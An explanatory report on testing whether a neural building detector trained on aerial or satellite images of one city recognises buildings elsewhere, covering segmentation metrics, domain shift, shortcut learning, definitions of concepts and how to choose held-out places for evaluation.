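# Testing whether a building detector trained in one city recognises buildings in general

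## What a building detector does and how it can fail in a new city

A building detector is a neural network that marks which parts of an aerial or satellite photograph are buildings. Planners, census offices and relief agencies use the maps it produces, especially where official maps are missing or old. Training a detector requires labelled images, which often come from only one or a few places, but its users want to run it on images of many others.

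In *Can Semantic Labeling Methods Generalize to Any City?* (2017), Maggiori, Tarabalka and colleagues ran a detector trained on a semirural area of France on an image of Zurich, and it marked most of Lake Zurich as building. The French images had contained water as well as buildings, so a simple lack of water in the training data can't explain the error. The researchers concluded that the network seemed to have learned "what a building looks like in that particular imagery" rather than in general. They offered the result as an illustration, without giving a score for Zurich, naming the sensor behind the image or testing which property of the lake caused the error. Still, it raises the question of whether any detector trained in one place has learned to recognise buildings in general or only as they look in its training images.

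### From image tile to building outline

Training starts with image tiles and reference footprints, which are outlines of the known buildings in each tile. A program converts the outlines into a mask, an image the same size as the tile with a 1 at every building pixel and a 0 everywhere else.

In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Large-Scale Remote Sensing Image Classification*, Maggiori, Tarabalka and colleagues (2016) first trained the French network on ten tiles covering 22.5 square kilometres, cut from a Pléiades satellite image of the Forez area with pixels half a metre wide. The building footprints came from OpenStreetMap, a map maintained by volunteers, but many buildings were missing and neighbouring outlines were displaced in different directions. The team therefore labelled one more tile by hand, in about two hours, and finished the training on it. For a detector meant to cover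 all of Africa, Sirko, Kashubin and colleagues (2021), in *Continental-Scale Building Detection from High Resolution Satellite Imagery*, used a far larger set of almost 100,000 training tiles of 600 × 600 pixels, with 1.67 million hand-labelled buildings.

The network gives each pixel in a tile a score between 0 and 1. In a convolutional network, the older of the two common designs, each layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter computes a weighted sum of the values beneath it, and training adjusts the weights. Early layers learn to respond to edges and blobs of colour, and later layers learn to respond to combinations of these. A pixel's colour is rarely enough to classify it. Maggiori, Tarabalka and colleagues (2016) explain in *High-Resolution Semantic Labeling with Convolutional Neural Networks* that a grey roof and an asphalt road can be exactly the same colour, and only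 the shapes around the pixel distinguish them. The size of the surrounding area the network uses depends on its design. In the basic Forez network, each pixel's score depended on about 32 metres of ground in every direction.

Transformers, the newer design, divide the image into small patches and combine information from all of them. *UniBuild* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) feeds tiles of 512 × 512 pixels to DINOv3, a transformer already trained on a huge collection of other images, and adds a decoder that turns the transformer's coarse output into a building probability for every pixel.

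With either design, training needs a number that measures how wrong the scores are, called the loss. This is usually cross-entropy. If *p* is the score, the loss is −log *p* for a building pixel and −log(1 − *p*) for any other pixel. A roof pixel therefore has a loss of about 0.11 if its score is 0.9, and 2.3 if its score is 0.1. The training program works out how a small change in each weight would alter the average loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Teams often modify this procedure. Sirko and colleagues made pixels along building edges count more in the loss, which helps the detector separate buildings that are close together. When they removed their training choices one at a time, removing this one made the biggest difference.

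Nothing in the procedure refers to buildings as such. The loss falls whenever the scores agree with the labels on the training tiles, and any image feature that produces agreement there will do, whether or not it goes with buildings anywhere else. (Rules that work only under the training conditions are known as shortcuts.)

Users run the finished detector over new tiles, label every pixel that scores above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5, as building, and join touching building pixels into objects. Software can then simplify the objects into polygons for a digital map. A higher threshold removes false buildings but also loses some real ones, and the right setting varies by place. Sirko and colleagues had to estimate separate thresholds for different parts of Africa to get the same share of correct detections in each.

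### Scoring the map

In a hypothetical tile of 10,000 pixels, 500 show buildings. A detector marks 400 pixels as building, 300 of them correctly. It therefore marks 100 pixels wrongly, misses 200 building pixels, and correctly leaves 9,400 unmarked. The standard measures are all calculated from these four counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Value on the invented tile |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of marked pixels that are building | 300 / 400 = 0.75 |
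| Recall | share of building pixels that the detector marked | 300 / 500 = 0.60 |
| F1 score | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67 |
| Intersection over union (IoU) | pixels that are building in both map and reference, divided by pixels that are building in either | 300 / (300 + 100 + 200) = 0.50 |
| Accuracy | share of all pixels with the right label | (300 + 9,400) / 10,000 = 0.97 |

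The accuracy is high even though the detector missed two fifths of the building area, because the tile includes 9,400 blank pixels that were easy to classify. A map showing no buildings would have an accuracy of 0.95 on this tile and an IoU of zero.

Real images can be more unbalanced than that. More than 90% of the 100 million image tiles that Sirko and colleagues sampled across Africa contained no buildings. On the Forez test tile, the first version of the French network had an accuracy of 0.991 but an IoU of only 0.48. A much simpler classifier, which judged each pixel only by its own colour, had an accuracy of 0.949 and an IoU of 0.19. The published scores imply that buildings covered between 1% and 2% of that tile, so a map showing no buildings would have had an accuracy of at least 0.98, higher than the simple classifier's.

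*Feature-Augmented Deep Networks for Multiscale Building Segmentation* (Maniyar, Kumar and Mai, 2025) includes a test image from Kitsap County, Washington State, for which accuracy is also misleading. The detector's accuracy was 0.75, but a map with no buildings marked would have scored about 0.94. Its IoU was 0.16 and its precision was 0.17, meaning that about five of every six pixels it marked as building were not building.

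Recall alone can also mislead in a way that matters for Zurich, because it doesn't fall when the detector marks other things as buildings. Suppose the invented tile also contains a lake of 4,000 pixels, and the detector marks all of it as building. Recall stays at 0.60 because the detector still finds the same buildings, but precision drops from 0.75 to 0.07 and IoU from 0.50 to 0.07.

F1 and IoU give the same information for a single set of pixels, since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), but F1 is larger unless both are 0 or 1. An F1 of 0.67 in one paper is therefore no better than an IoU of 0.50 in another. Some papers count whole buildings instead of pixels, and treat a detected object as correct if its overlap with a reference building reaches a threshold, often an IoU of 0.5. Pixel and building scores can differ a lot, because one warehouse covers as many pixels as many huts together.

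### Why buildings differ, and why images of them differ

Buildings themselves vary from place to place. *Semantic Segmentation from Remote Sensor Data and the Exploitation of Latent Learning* (2019) mentions red shingles and flat roofs among the features that vary between European and American towns. The range across Africa is much wider. Sirko and colleagues describe round thatched roofs that human labellers struggled to tell from trees, so the labellers were instructed to look for paths, clearings and shadows. Houses made of local earth or stone blend into the ground, and in Timbuktu the detector did poorly because roofs and sand had nearly the same tone. Some settlements are so dense that the boundaries between buildings aren't visible, and some buildings are only six pixels across.

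Small buildings are harder to detect partly because they cover fewer pixels. They are also easier to obscure. Trees, power lines and taller neighbours can cover them, as *MapAI* (2024) notes, and shadow reduces the contrast at their edges. If a detector was trained in a city of large, well-separated blocks, its training data may have included few such cases.

In Beira, Mozambique, the detector in *Drones4Good* (2023) found the larger buildings but missed most of the smaller ones, with a precision of 77% and a recall of 45%. The paper attributes the drop in performance to differences from the training areas, including building sizes and roof materials. That is plausible, but the same detector seemed to work about as well in Kathmandu as in Europe, although roofs and density differ there too. This suggests that unfamiliar roofs don't always make a detector fail, but the evidence is weak because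 it comes from looking at the maps, without a score.

The rest of the variation comes from the camera and from how the picture is processed afterwards, and it can be large even when the buildings stay the same. Images differ in resolution, so a house that fills hundreds of pixels in an aerial photograph may be smaller than a single pixel from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, which is 10 metres wide. The angle of the camera also matters. A picture taken from directly above shows only a building's roof, while one taken from the side also shows walls, and the roof outline shifts away from the footprint on the ground. *SiZeUp* (2026) reports that existing methods of extracting footprints perform poorly on low-altitude images of this kind.

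Season changes the vegetation around a building, the height of the sun and the length of the shadows. *Toward Seasonal Guidelines for Robust Deep-Learning Sentinel-2 Building Detection* (Romaszewski, Drejer and colleagues, 2026) studies these effects using Sentinel-2 images of the Warsaw region from 65 dates. Each image comes in two versions, one corrected for haze and airborne particles and one uncorrected, so the same roof on the same day has different pixel values depending on which version someone downloads.

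Even neighbouring places can differ in this way. The Inria benchmark, a collection of labelled aerial images that Maggiori and colleagues published along with the Zurich picture, includes Kitsap County. The county's tiles come from two flights whose images look very different.

Maniyar and colleagues showed that image processing alone can affect a detector's performance. They stretched the contrast of one satellite image of Chandigarh, India. Recall rose from 0.25 to 0.52 for a version of their detector that used derived layers, such as an edge map and a vegetation index, but only from 0.66 to 0.70 for the version that used ordinary colours. The buildings, satellite and date were identical, so the appearance of Indian buildings can't fully explain the first version's low recall on the original image.

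Moving a detector from one city to another usually involves both kinds of change at once. Huang and colleagues still treat this as an unsolved problem in 2026. They write that models trained on a single public dataset tend to learn representations specific to that data and perform worse on sensors or resolutions they were not trained on.

### Two readings of the Zurich map

Maniyar and colleagues ran into a similar error, and their guess at its cause might also explain what happened at the lake. In another Kitsap image, their detector marked over 30% of the water pixels as building. The affected water was unusually bright, from sun glint or an overexposed sensor, and bright roofs are among the things such networks learn to detect. The error occurred even though they had trained the detector on a mixture of five datasets from several continents. They inferred the cause from looking at the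 image, and did not darken the water to see whether the false buildings went away.

The French network's narrow view may also have played a part. If the version that produced the Zurich map was like the basic one, its view around a pixel in the middle of the lake contained only water, with no shoreline to help classify it. A semirural training area might have had ponds and rivers but very few stretches of unbroken water, so even though the training images contained water, they might have included almost no examples resembling the middle of the lake.

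These guesses about what triggered the failure leave two explanations open. The detector may lack the category of building, having learned only a rule about how roofs look in one satellite image of Forez, perhaps something like "pale, smooth and not a field", which also fits Swiss lake water. Or it may have the category but be unable to apply it to these images, because a different sensor or colour treatment has shifted the pixel values so far that the early filters respond wrongly and cause errors in everything built on them. Someone who knows what a house is might similarly fail to find one in a photographic negative. Maggiori and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation, with a "seems", but the second would have produced the same map.

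## What would count as learning the category of buildings

Choosing between these explanations requires a clearer idea of what a detector could have learned from its training images. The common claim that a model that fails elsewhere has only memorised its training data can mean several things, each of which needs a different test.

### Three things called memorising

A detector could store individual training examples. Networks have the capacity to do this, since Freiesleben (2023) notes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that they can perfectly fit random noise, which contains nothing to learn except the examples themselves. Such a detector would in effect hold a list of training tiles and their masks, and would have no basis for labelling the next street. Pigeons seem to have done something similar in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of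 Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*. The birds spent almost 12 weeks learning to tell benign from malignant masses in a set of mammograms. One pair reached about 80% correct and another about 60%, but all of them failed on new mammograms.

A detector could also learn regularities that hold throughout the source city but not elsewhere. If nearly every roof in the city is orange tile and little else there is orange, the detector could learn to identify buildings by that colour. This would work even on streets in that city that the detector has never seen, so calling it memorising is a bit misleading.

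Finally, a detector could learn regularities that hold for buildings generally, perhaps involving roof edges and the shadows beside them. This is what users want, although someone could also call it memorising, since the weights store these regularities in the same way as the orange rule.

Researchers usually make a test set by setting aside a random share of the labelled tiles. The detector hasn't seen these tiles, so testing on them shows whether it has merely memorised its training examples. It doesn't show whether the detector relies on the orange rule, because the test roofs are orange too. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021), Dagaev, Roads and colleagues give the example of a horse detector that relies on green grass. It may do well in Spain, where its training images come from, but fail in snowy Siberia. They argue that a test set from Spain is enough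 to estimate how far the detector has overfitted its training images, but that "assessing shortcuts depends on all possible unseen data".

They also measured the effect, using handwritten digits whose colour went with the digit. A large network scored 0.999 on new coloured digits and 0.384 on ordinary ones. A very simple classifier, with little ability to learn shapes, scored only 0.029 lower than the network on the coloured digits, which was a warning that the network's high score might not come from learning shapes. The French detector passes a rough version of this check. It did far better on the Forez test tile than the classifier that judged each pixel by its own colour, so single-pixel colour can't account for its score there, though local patterns of colour and texture still could.

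### Why several rules can fit the same images

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The stars were also larger, so they contained more white pixels. At least three rules solve this task, based on shape, the number of white pixels, or position. All three work on the training pictures and on new pictures made in the same way, so the network's score on such pictures can't show which rule it learned.

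When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the position rule. They could have tested for pixel counting by varying the sizes of the shapes.

The network in this example connected every pixel to every unit in its first layer. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network couldn't have used position in this way, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. A building detector is therefore unlikely to learn that buildings are in the top left of a tile. But the argument also applies to features other than position. In a city of orange roofs along paved roads, a detector could identify buildings by their outline, their colour or their distance from the road, and the three rules might agree on nearly every tile.

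Nothing in the training images marks one of these rules as the correct one. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". They adapt a maxim that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan proposed for animal behaviour, and suggest that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning adequately explains its results. This is a reasonable default, but it only assigns the burden of proof. If a detector did well in ten very different cities, a shortcut would have to explain all ten successes, which the rule "orange means building" couldn't do.

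Training can settle on a shortcut when a better rule is available, partly because of the loss. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. If colour already gives nearly every pixel the right score, the loss is close to zero and learning about outlines would reduce it very little. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses the competition between a shortcut and the true rule in a two-layer network. The true rule is "exactly one of these two inputs is on", and a simpler feature is also correlated with the label. The simpler feature eventually suppresses the true one, and it inevitably dominates if its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

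Another theoretical paper from 2026, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang), gives a more optimistic result. In its analysis, training on small random batches of examples, the usual practice, ends up favouring the correct feature, while training on all the examples at once favours the shortcut. The result assumes that separate parts of the network have already specialised in the two features. The two papers analyse different simplified networks, so neither settles what a building detector will do. The outcome probably depends on how well the shortcut works. In a city with a fair number of grey roofs, the orange rule would still have a substantial loss, so training would keep pushing the detector towards something better.

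### Equal scores at home, different detectors

Repeating the training can also produce a different rule. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), by D'Amour and colleagues, calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The classifiers' accuracy was almost the same on the ordinary test set but varied much more on harder tests with altered or unusual images.

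D'Amour and colleagues distinguish cases in which several rules fit the training data equally well from structural failures, in which the wrong rule fits best. If colour predicts buildings better than any other cue in the source city, detectors trained from new seeds will keep relying on colour. If colour and outline predict them equally well, one run may produce a detector that transfers and the next a detector that doesn't. A researcher who trains only once could then conclude either that a transferable detector can be learned from that city or that it can't.

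*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) reports a failure that looks more structural. Three image classifiers each had an accuracy of 60% on images from before 2013, the period of their training data. On images from 2016 to 2018, the accuracy of all three fell, by 7% on average and by 30% on images from Africa. The classifiers weren't all of the same design, yet all of them failed on the images from Africa, so chance in training is unlikely to be the explanation.

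### Defining a shortcut

This report has so far defined a shortcut as any rule that works on data like the training data and fails when conditions change. Li and colleagues list two other kinds of definition. One counts features whose link with the label isn't causal, and the other counts features that tiny changes to the image can disrupt. The same feature can be a shortcut under one definition but not another. For example, a building causes its shadow, so a causal definition might not count shadows as a shortcut, but a detector that needs shadows will fail on an overcast day.

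Their own definition compares pairs of images. Take two features of an image patch: whether it is orange, and whether it shows a roof. Suppose that the second always matches the correct label. Some pairs of patches differ only in colour, such as an orange roof and a grey roof. Others differ only in whether they show a roof, such as an orange roof and an orange clay tennis court. For each pair, write 1 if the detector gives both patches the same label and 0 if it doesn't. Then subtract 1 if their correct labels are the same, or 0 if they differ. Let S(colour) be the average result for pairs that differ only in colour, and S(roof) the average for pairs that differ only in whether they show a roof. Colour is a shortcut relative to roofs if S(colour) is less than S(roof), and the size of the shortcut bias is

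(S(roof) − S(colour)) / 2.

Consider a detector that marks everything orange and nothing else. It gives the two roofs different labels although both are buildings, so S(colour) = 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the orange roof and the tennis court the same label although only the roof is a building, so S(roof) = 1 − 0 = 1. Its bias is 1, the maximum. A detector that labels every patch correctly has a bias of 0.

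This is useful for measuring reliance on a cue that someone has named in advance, but less useful for deciding whether a detector uses shortcuts at all. Li and colleagues prove that if a task has a feature that always matches the label, every model that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has some shortcut relative to that feature. Their definition of a shortcut is so broad that when an ordinary detector finds some buildings and misses others, its own output, treated as a feature, meets it.

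*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on choosing the best algorithm for a given problem, defines a spurious feature by comparing two sets of data instead. A feature is spurious if it adds information about the label beyond what the core features give in the training data, but adds none in the data the model is used on. By this definition, orange could be a spurious feature for a detector that moves from Lisbon to Timbuktu, and a good one for a detector that moves to another town with orange roofs. So whether a cue counts as local depends on which places the claim about "buildings in general" is meant to cover.

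### Three ways a new city can differ

Statisticians use probabilities to describe how training and test data differ. Let *x* be an image patch and *y* the correct label of its central pixel, 1 for building and 0 for anything else. P(x) describes how often each kind of patch occurs, P(y) gives the share of pixels that are building, and P(y|x) is the probability that the central pixel is building, given what the patch looks like.

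A change in P(x) means that the new city contains different kinds of patches, or the same kinds in different proportions, though the correct label for any given patch can stay the same. For example, a detector trained in a city of tiled roofs may be tested on thatch, or on a large lake like the one at Zurich. Freiesleben points out that the training data determine the best predictor only for inputs that can occur in them. Two detectors could therefore agree on every patch in the source city and still disagree about thatch, because training penalised neither answer.

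A change in P(y) means that buildings cover more or less of the ground. Suppose an appearance is 20 times as common among building pixels as among other pixels, in both places. If 2% of pixels are building, as in a rural area like Forez, the odds that a pixel with this appearance is building are 20 × 0.02/0.98, a probability of 0.29. If 30% are building, the odds are 20 × 0.30/0.70, a probability of 0.90. A detector that has learned the rural probability will leave such pixels unmarked at a threshold of 0.5, even in the dense city, where most of them are buildings. It would miss many buildings there even though it recognises their appearance as well as it did in the rural area, and a lower threshold would recover them.

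Networks can also exploit such differences in frequency. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, partly from a metal token on the scan. It could then make fairly good predictions from how common pneumonia was at that hospital, using little information about the disease itself. A building detector trained on several cities could similarly learn to recognise the city and base its guesses on how densely built that city is.

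A change in P(y|x) means that the same appearance should get a different label. A smooth, sand-coloured rectangle may usually be a roof in one city and bare ground in another. If identical patches have different correct labels in the two cities, no single rule based on the patch alone can be right in both, and the detector needs new labels or information about where it is. A wider view of the image may also resolve the conflict, since a shadow or a path to a doorway might distinguish the roof from the ground in both cities. Some changes in P(y|x) therefore exist only because the detector is given too small a part of the image.

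These changes often occur together. In the example with 2% and 30% coverage, changing P(y) also changed P(y|x), the probability that something with a given appearance is a building, because the calculation held fixed what buildings look like. It is still useful to separate the categories, because adjusting a threshold may repair one kind of loss while another requires new labels. P(y|x) can also change for a reason unrelated to the city, if two groups of people labelled buildings by different rules.

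### What the labels count as a building

A building is roughly a structure with a roof and walls that people put up to shelter themselves or their things. Most of this definition is about function and construction, which an overhead image shows only indirectly, so the people who draw the reference footprints have to infer them.

The labelling rules Sirko and colleagues used for the African images behind the Open Buildings dataset show how much judgement it takes to decide what counts as a building. In compounds with houses, labellers had to ignore smaller outbuildings such as grain stores. A grain store has walls and a roof and shelters something, so it is a building by the ordinary definition. Structures only a few metres across were also difficult to label because they are close to the limit of what is detectable in 50-centimetre imagery. The rules also excluded enclosure walls, which labellers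 could recognise by the shadow falling inside them. Where adjoining buildings had no visible boundary, labellers put the whole group in a separate "dense buildings" class, which the team converted to ordinary building labels for training.

These rules are sensible, but others would be too. Suppose a detector trained on a map that includes sheds marks every grain store in an African village. Under the Open Buildings rules, those detections count as errors and lower its precision, even though most people would call grain stores buildings. A researcher who saw only the score might conclude that the detector hadn't learned the category.

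Mistakes in the labels cause a similar problem. Sirko and colleagues found that scores were low at two sparsely populated test sites, in Sierra Leone and Mozambique, partly because the labellers had missed real buildings. Mistakes in the training labels can also teach a detector a false rule. At one stage, the team's best detector failed to find buildings next to the black areas where some satellite images ended, and the team traced this to incorrect training labels. The rule had nothing to do with buildings themselves, and a test set with the same labelling error would not have revealed it.

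To tell thatched huts from trees, labellers looked for paths, clearings and shadows, which aren't part of the hut. Geirhos and colleagues call it a shortcut when a network identifies cows by the grass around them, and a detector that also used paths to find huts might seem to deserve the same criticism. One possible difference between the labellers and the detector is that a person knows why paths lead to houses, and can work out that a path leading to a well doesn't indicate a house.

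### What having the concept requires

Whether that difference matters depends on what it takes to have a concept, and philosophers disagree about this. One view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) is that concepts are abilities. Having the concept of a cat might mean being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. The first of these abilities suggests that a detector has learned the category if it reliably sorts buildings from everything else in many different contexts. Zentall, Wasserman and colleagues, in *Concept Learning in Animals*, apply a similar standard when they credit animals with perceptual classes, which group objects by shared attributes. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* reports that pigeons have learned a version of the building task, distinguishing aerial images of man-made structures from images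 of natural ones.

The main objection is that an animal or a network can sort correctly for the wrong reason. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. However many contexts a test includes, some unintended rule might fit them all. Each unfamiliar city added to the test eliminates some of the possible rules, but more than one always remains.

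A stricter standard requires the detector to use the right features. Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept: the part must respond to instances of the concept, and removing or altering it must change how the concept figures in the network's predictions. He also distinguishes kinds of features a classifier might use. For buildings, these could include the outline of the roof, which comes close to defining the object; the paths and shadows that people use as clues; fine textures that reliably indicate roofing but that people never notice; and accidents of the dataset, such as the orange of one city. The rats would fail this standard, and researchers can test whether a detector meets it by altering features and seeing what happens to the predictions.

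A standard that requires a detector to use the right features must specify which features those are. Philosophers have long tried to define ordinary concepts by lists of necessary and sufficient features, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that very few of the attempts succeeded. Prototype theory avoids this problem by requiring only that an object have enough of the typical features, so a round hut can be a building without having corners. But it doesn't settle whether fine textures count as right features. If the right features are the ones humans use, a detector would fail the standard for using any other cue, even one that works everywhere. If they are the ones that are reliable everywhere, the standard is not very different from reliable sorting.

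The most demanding view is that having the concept of a building requires knowing what buildings are for. The best support for this view comes from cases in which a thing's appearance doesn't match its category. Even children judge that a dog remains a dog after surgery has made it look like a raccoon. Similarly, a bunker is still a building when grass covers it, and printing roof tiles on a tarpaulin doesn't make it one. Supporters of the "theory theory" explain such judgements by saying that a concept gets its content from its place in a wider theory of the world. A detector that produces one score per pixel has no such theory. At most it seems to have what the philosopher Florian Boge, in Freiesleben's summary, calls a functional concept proxy, which can stand in for a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. *Unit Testing for Concepts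 in Neural Networks* (2022) turns the philosopher Jerry Fodor's criteria for concepts into tests for networks. According to the theory behind these tests, anything that has the concepts "grey" and "car" can combine them predictably into "grey car". An ordinary building detector has only one category, so it has nothing to combine.

The strongest objection to the theory theory is that it makes concepts too hard to share. An architect and a five-year-old have very different beliefs about buildings, and if those beliefs determine the content of the concept, it isn't clear that they have the same concept. There is also a practical difficulty, because if no pixel-labelling network could have the concept, then a detector that works in fifty countries and one that fails in the next town both lack it, and the difference between them still needs explaining.

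Reliable sorting is therefore the most useful standard for judging whether a detector trained in one city recognises buildings in general. Evidence about features helps to predict how far the sorting will extend beyond the places tested. A detector can also learn the category partly, just as a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has, as Freiesleben says, partly learned addition.

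### Rival hypotheses and their predictions

The two explanations of the Zurich map are also hypotheses about any detector trained in one city. The first is that the detector has learned only local cues. The second is that it has learned a general category, but its filters and threshold are calibrated to the colours, contrast and building density of the source city. A third possibility is that it has learned a mixture of local and more general cues, and how well it works in a new city depends on how many of them hold there.

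The mixture hypothesis is the easiest to believe but also the hardest to refute, since almost any loss of accuracy is compatible with some mixture. Researchers can test it if they specify beforehand which cues are involved and in which cities they should fail. The other two hypotheses can also be hard to tell apart. If a new camera makes orange roofs look brown, correcting the colours will help both a detector that has a general category and one that relies on orange. The correction is more informative in a city where the roofs really are a different colour.

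| Test | Local cues only | General category, local calibration | Mixture of cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tiles from the source city | High score | High score | High score |
| Unseen city, same kind of imagery | Good where the cues happen to hold, very poor elsewhere | Small loss, mostly from differences in building density | Loss grows as buildings and surroundings become less familiar |
| Source city, different camera or season | Large loss if the change affects the cues, otherwise little | Possibly large loss, although the buildings are the same | Partial loss |
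| Unseen city with different roofs, after correcting colours and threshold | Little recovery | Most of the loss disappears | Some recovery |
| Source-city images with one cue altered, such as roof colour | Very large loss if it is a cue the detector relies on | Little loss if the new colours are within the familiar range | Moderate loss, and more when several cues change together |
| Several detectors with different random seeds, tested in an unseen city | Similar failures if one cue dominates | Similar scores after recalibration | Scores vary more than they do at home |

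## Choosing the places to hold out

Each of these predictions depends on what the test images share with the training images, which researchers control mainly by choosing which places to keep out of training. Some local cues, such as one builder's roof tiles, are found only within a single housing estate. Others, such as the length of shadows, are shared by all images from the same flight, and a labelling rule may apply across a whole country. A test can reveal that a detector relies on a local cue only if that cue is absent from the test area.

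| Held-out places | What a good score supports | Local cues that training and test images may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random tiles | The detector can fill gaps between labelled tiles | Almost all of them, including the roofs of a single estate |
| Separated blocks within a city | It can map unlabelled districts of that city | The city's usual materials and street layout, the camera, the season, the labelling rules |
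| Whole cities | It works in similar cities elsewhere | National building styles, the image provider, the labelling rules |
| Whole countries | It works across borders in that part of the world | Climate, vegetation, regional materials, often the satellite |
| Whole continents | It works far from any labelled image | The sensor and labelling team, if they are the same, and materials common worldwide, such as sheet metal |

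### Random tiles and their neighbours

Suppose a city has 50 housing estates, each with its own roof colour and each covering 20 image tiles, and a detector has learned only the roof colours in its training tiles. If a researcher sets aside a random fifth of the 1,000 tiles for testing, each estate contributes about 16 tiles to training and four to the test. The detector has then learned the colour of practically every test roof, and its score is almost perfect. If the researcher sets aside ten whole estates instead, there are still 800 training tiles and 200 test tiles, but the detector finds none of the test roofs.

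Things close together tend to be more alike than things far apart, which is called spatial autocorrelation. Statisticians measure it by comparing pairs of observations at increasing distances. The distance at which pairs stop becoming more different is called the range. A test tile within that range of a training tile partly repeats it.

Overlapping tiles can also put the same pixels in both the training and validation sets. *GeoAI-Based Post-Segmentation Quality Validation of Building Footprints via Spatial Feature Engineering* (Chowdhury, Tuli and colleagues, 2026) describes two building detectors trained on drone images of one site in Bangladesh. The team cut out squares 256 pixels wide at intervals of 128 pixels and set aside 10% of the 17,512 squares for validation. With this spacing, each pixel away from the edge of the site appears in four squares. If the team chose the validation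 squares at random, the chance that a validation pixel's other three squares were also set aside is 0.1³, so about 99.9% of the validation pixels were also used for training. The team used the validation squares only to monitor training. If a score from such squares were published as a test result, it would be very close to accuracy on the training data.

*Machine Learning for Aerial Image Labeling* (Mnih, 2013) also used a random split, but its large tiles don't seem to overlap. Its Massachusetts Buildings dataset has 151 aerial images of the Boston area, each covering 2.25 square kilometres, with 137 for training, four for validation and ten for testing. The network's breakeven point, the value at which precision and recall are equal, was 0.915 on the test images. Maggiori and colleagues later objected that the test images are "holes" in the training area, and that the images tend to resemble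 one another and have similar colours. The tiles are 1.5 kilometres across, so most estates probably fall within a single tile. But the test images still share Boston's typical houses with the training images, so the score shows that the network could fill gaps in a map of Boston.

Mnih tested a road detector, rather than a building detector, in another city. After training on 1,108 images from across Massachusetts, the network had a breakeven point of 0.887 on test images from that state and only 0.561 on images of Buffalo, New York. The breakeven point uses whichever threshold makes precision and recall equal on each test set, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the drop. Another network, trained on less than three square kilometres of Buffalo, scored 0.796, even though the Massachusetts network was trained on almost 2,500 square kilometres.

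Much of the loss seems to have come from colour. When Mnih adjusted the Buffalo images to match the overall colour distribution of the Massachusetts ones, which required no labels, the score rose to 0.810. When he instead continued training the network on the small labelled set from Buffalo, it rose to 0.879. The colour adjustment achieved nearly four fifths of the improvement that the labels did. This could mean that the network had learned to detect roads in general but was calibrated to local colours, or that it relied on one shade of grey. Colour adjustment might help less with buildings, because roofs probably vary more between cities than asphalt does.

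### Blocks within the same cities

*ACBDT* (2026) describes a detector that combines radar and optical satellite images, with pixels 10 metres wide, to find buildings in eight cities in the Yangtze Delta, including Shanghai and Nanjing. The researchers divided the tiles into contiguous blocks because a random split would separate neighbouring tiles, which "share morphology, acquisition geometry, and annotation style". They used 80% of the tiles for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for a final test, on which the detector had an IoU of 0.856.

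When whole blocks are held out for testing, the detector can't score well by using cues specific to a single estate or district, except along borders where a training block touches a test block. Leaving a gap between the blocks would fix this. The detector can still use cues shared across a whole city. The researchers therefore limit their conclusions to the delta and state that they did not test held-out cities or other seasons.

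A detector could score well across eight cities by learning a separate set of local cues for each, and then fail in a ninth. A good score across the eight is therefore not enough to show that it would work in cities in general.

### Testing at home and away

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used camera traps for a cleaner test of recognition in new places. These fixed cameras in the wild take pictures when heat or movement triggers them. Each camera's background hardly changes, so a network can learn it along with the animals.

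The researchers picked 20 camera locations at random from the American Southwest. They kept nine for testing at unseen locations and one for model selection. At the other ten, they trained on pictures from even days and tested on pictures from odd days. Splitting by a single date would have put different seasons, with different vegetation and animals, in the training and test sets. Staying within one region kept the species much the same, so the main difference between the two tests was whether the network had seen the location before.

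A network that named the animal from the whole picture was wrong 19% of the time at familiar locations and 41% of the time at new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the errors to 8% and 20%. The error still more than doubled at new locations, so the visible background can't be the whole explanation. Lighting and camera angle also differ between locations, and cropping doesn't remove those differences. The change of location affected finding the animals less than naming them. A network that drew boxes around animals had an average precision of about 77% at familiar locations and 71% at new ones.

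Either test alone would have been hard to interpret. The 41% error at the new locations might only mean that blurred pictures of bobcats at night are difficult, but the familiar locations had such pictures too, and the error there was 19%. Testing only at familiar locations would not have shown that the error depends on location. The comparison assumes that the new locations aren't inherently harder. Choosing them at random makes a large difference in difficulty less likely, but nine locations are too few to rule it out. Mnih found signs of such a difference in his building data, where the Buffalo test images seemed easier than the Massachusetts ones. That would make the network's loss of performance in Buffalo look smaller than it was.

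One way to test a building detector is to run it on separated blocks of the source city and on blocks of an unseen city, using images from the same sensor and season.

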